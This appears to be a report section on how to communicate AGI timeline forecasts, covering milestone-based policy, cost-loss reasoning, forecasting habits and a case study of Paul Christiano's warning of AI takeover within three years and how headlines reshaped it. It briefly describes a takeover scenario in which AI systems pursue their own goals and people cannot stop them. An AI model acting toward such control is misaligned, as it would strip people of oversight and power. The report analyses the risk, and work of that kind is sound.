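Milestones also work whether AI comes early or late, if someone notices them in time. RAND's second example shows how hard that could be, because companies hold the evidence about how much of their research AI does and can keep it private. Sarma and colleagues add that yearly assessments would be too slow if AGI arrives in the late 2020s. The milestones in their review are also better defined than the responses, since "revise your assumptions" doesn't commit anyone to anything. Firmer responses would name the law or budget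 that takes effect.

Some preparations, such as negotiating a treaty or building a new research field, take years and can't wait for a milestone. Ord expects the uncertainty about timing to last until the events are already happening, when only the bluntest responses will be left. The case for setting milestones in advance rests on judgement, since nobody has tested how the public reacts to a warning of this kind.

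### Acting without agreeing on a date

Ord warns officials against picking whichever date suits them from the credible range. He compares such officials to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as normal because the experts also consider it credible that it won't.

Two forecasters who disagree about timing came close to agreeing about what to do. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil put the chance of a runaway acceleration in AI progress over the next three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both thought governments needed a serious plan and didn't have one.

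Their agreement had limits, because Erdil thought it was too early for a pause. The cost-loss rule shows why forecasters can agree on cheap precautions and disagree about expensive ones. Suppose both men thought such an acceleration had an even chance of ending in disaster, though in fact they disagree about that too. Erdil would then put the chance of disaster at 5–10% and Kokotajlo would put it at more than 25%. A precaution costing 2% as much as the disaster would be worth taking on either view, but one costing 20% as much would be worth taking only on Kokotajlo's.

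Some campaigners go further and say that people should discuss dates less. One pause campaigner has seen people abandon good projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which usually turned out to be worse. On this view, a strategy that changes with every new forecast is fragile. An opponent replied that detailed forecasts have persuaded people in government who would otherwise have worked on something else. Both could be right, since officials who are new to AGI need different information from campaigners who already focus on it.

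A policy that doesn't depend on an arrival date still makes sense after a year without major AI advances, but it can come too late. If officials are told only to prepare whatever the date, they may start with the slowest measures. A forecaster can prevent that by giving a deadline for the action.

### Habits that help in any format

Some advice applies no matter how a forecaster presents the date. Very little of it has been tested on AI forecasts, and some of it hasn't been tested at all.

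| Advice | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Give a number as well as words | Experiments on unlikely events, including those by Jenkins and colleagues, though words did better when the unlikely event didn't happen |
| Say early on that the forecast will change | Experiments on vaccines and COVID-19 guidance |
| Show old forecasts beside the new one | Experiments on how people read revisions |
| Name the milestone and the conditions | Judgement, supported by the arithmetic of trust |
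| Put the median in the title or first line | Judgement, supported by the headlines of January 2026 |
| Say in advance what would change your mind | Judgement |
| Update on a schedule | Judgement |
| Grade old predictions publicly | Evidence from tournaments that scoring improves forecasts, but only judgement that it raises trust |
| Bet on the forecast | Judgement |

A forecast's conditions are easily lost when other people summarize it. Patel opened the November discussion by saying Kokotajlo believes AI is likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo replied that he didn't think everyone would probably be dead in a couple of years, but he did think people would probably lose control of AI unless the companies slowed down substantially. A forecaster who isn't present can't restore a missing condition, so the condition has to be in the same sentence as the date.

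Forecasts are also more useful when they are conditional. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a policy would change that chance. The official would learn much more from two estimates, one assuming AI development at full speed and one assuming a slowdown.

Putting the median in the title would have avoided only some of *AI 2027*'s trouble, because readers would have taken "AI 2030" as a prediction for 2030. A title with a deadline and a probability is safer, such as "A 57% chance of AGI by the end of 2030" for the invented forecast at the start of this report. But that title is ugly, and fewer people would have read the story under it.

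Forecasters can most easily decide what would change their minds by working it out with someone who holds a different view. At the end of their discussion, Kokotajlo and Erdil made predictions for 2027. Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, expected AI that could beat any video game on the sales platform Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo would hardly be surprised by either, so they won't do much to settle the argument. The automation of AI research is a better test, because Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not in 2027, and a year without it would favour Erdil.

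Updating a forecast on a schedule makes a revision look less like a reaction to bad news. The AI Futures Project intends to update regularly, but its second-quarter update for 2026, which it called "Q2.5", came out in mid-August, partly because the group had been busy finishing *AI 2040*. The delay did no obvious harm, but a group that published late only when its forecasts looked bad would soon lose the benefit of a schedule.

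Even a small bet is useful because both sides have to agree on an event and a deadline. In a bet on catastrophe, the sceptic pays the forecaster first, since nobody could collect afterwards, and the forecaster pays back more if the date passes safely. *AI 2027* came with an offer of bets, and with thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. The prizes reward good criticism before anyone can tell which side of a bet was right.

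### Rewriting a three-year warning

Christiano's lectures in Toronto in November 2026 show how quickly a careful forecast can be repeated in several careless versions. He once led work at OpenAI on making AI do what people intend, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), in Forbes Australia, reported his warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" under a headline that called it a "three-year alarm bell".

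*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and "calling the shots", with people as unable to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the American military. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, and lower, though still exceptionally high, if governments slowed AI down. He also saw a meaningful risk in the next 6 to 12 months, but said that much of the risk lay further out. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026) reports that he changed the period to 6 to 18 months the next evening.

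A week later, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the first-year risk of takeover at closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

These figures are compatible, though a steady risk that adds up to 50% over three years would be about 21% a year, significantly more than 10%. But the headlines make it look as though Christiano had changed his mind. Within eight days, readers could have seen a three-year alarm, a subtitle on Wells's article claiming that AI "will probably kill most of us", and Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Wells's subtitle goes further than his own report, in which Christiano gave even odds of a takeover if development continued at full speed and thought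 it "reasonably likely" that many people would then die. Constantin's headline is the best of the three because it includes both a probability and a period, but it identifies Christiano by his seat on OpenAI's board, although he had stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a 50% chance of disaster from pressing ahead at full speed, but omits the three-year limit.

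According to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, the lectures began on 9 November 2026, so the three years end on 9 November 2029. If AI hasn't taken over by then, what a reader can fairly conclude depends first on whether anyone slowed it down. If nobody did, the safe outcome in Christiano's 50-50 forecast happened, and a reader who began with 50% trust in him should lower it to about 33%. If governments did slow AI down, the reader should lose less trust in him, but nobody can say how much less because he gave no number for that case.

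The reader also needs to know whether superintelligence has arrived. If it hasn't, Christiano expected the technology too soon, and his view of its dangers remains untested. If it arrived in 2027 and people are still in charge two years later, he was right about the technology and probably too pessimistic about controlling it. Neither outcome would justify concluding that the danger has passed, since he said in the first lecture that much of the risk was further out.

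Someone who saw only the Forbes report would have none of this information. One reader might have taken "high risk" to mean 20% and another 90%, in which case the first reader's trust should fall to 44% and the second's to 9%.

Here is the same warning with odds and a condition:

> If companies keep developing AI as fast as they can, there is about a 50% chance that AI will take over by November 2029. The chance in the first year is more than 10%. A serious slowdown would reduce both risks.

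And here it is as a demand tied to a milestone:

> AI companies can't yet stop thieves from copying their most advanced methods. They should stop improving their training algorithms until independent inspectors confirm that they can prevent this theft. If AI is doing more than half of the research at any leading company before then, governments should enforce the stop.

The second version draws on what Christiano told Patel. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until their security is good enough, because otherwise a rival could steal the results and race ahead while the companies tried to slow down. Constantin reports that Christiano said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently broken into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that fixing the problem would take months, possibly up to 12. The milestone comes from the RAND review, and the inspectors and the government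 order are additions for this example.

| | Original | With odds | With a milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a listener learns at once | The danger is close and serious | How likely it is, by when and on what condition | What companies and governments should do |
| November 2029, no takeover and no slowdown | Trust falls to anywhere from 44% to 9%, depending on how people understood "high" | Trust falls to about 33% | Depends on whether AI passed the halfway mark and what followed |
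| Takeover in 2027 | The warning was right but said little about the first year | The warning gave that year more than a 10% chance | The warning helped only if someone measured the milestone in time |
| Main loss | Nobody can score it | It is long, and a headline may keep only "50%" | It gives no idea how soon, so it may not seem urgent |

The version with odds would be better for a lecture or an interview, where people have time for three sentences. It needs one more number, the chance of takeover after a slowdown, which only Christiano could supply. Without that number, a government that slowed AI down and then saw no takeover in 2029 couldn't tell whether its policy had worked or the risk had been small anyway.

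The milestone version suits a hearing or a bill because a legislator can vote on it. It also shifts the argument from whether Christiano is right about the date to whether companies can protect their systems, which inspectors could check within a year. He would still have to win that argument, since he admitted to Patel that few people share his view that companies should stop now. Anyone who asked him why it was so urgent would also be asking for a date.
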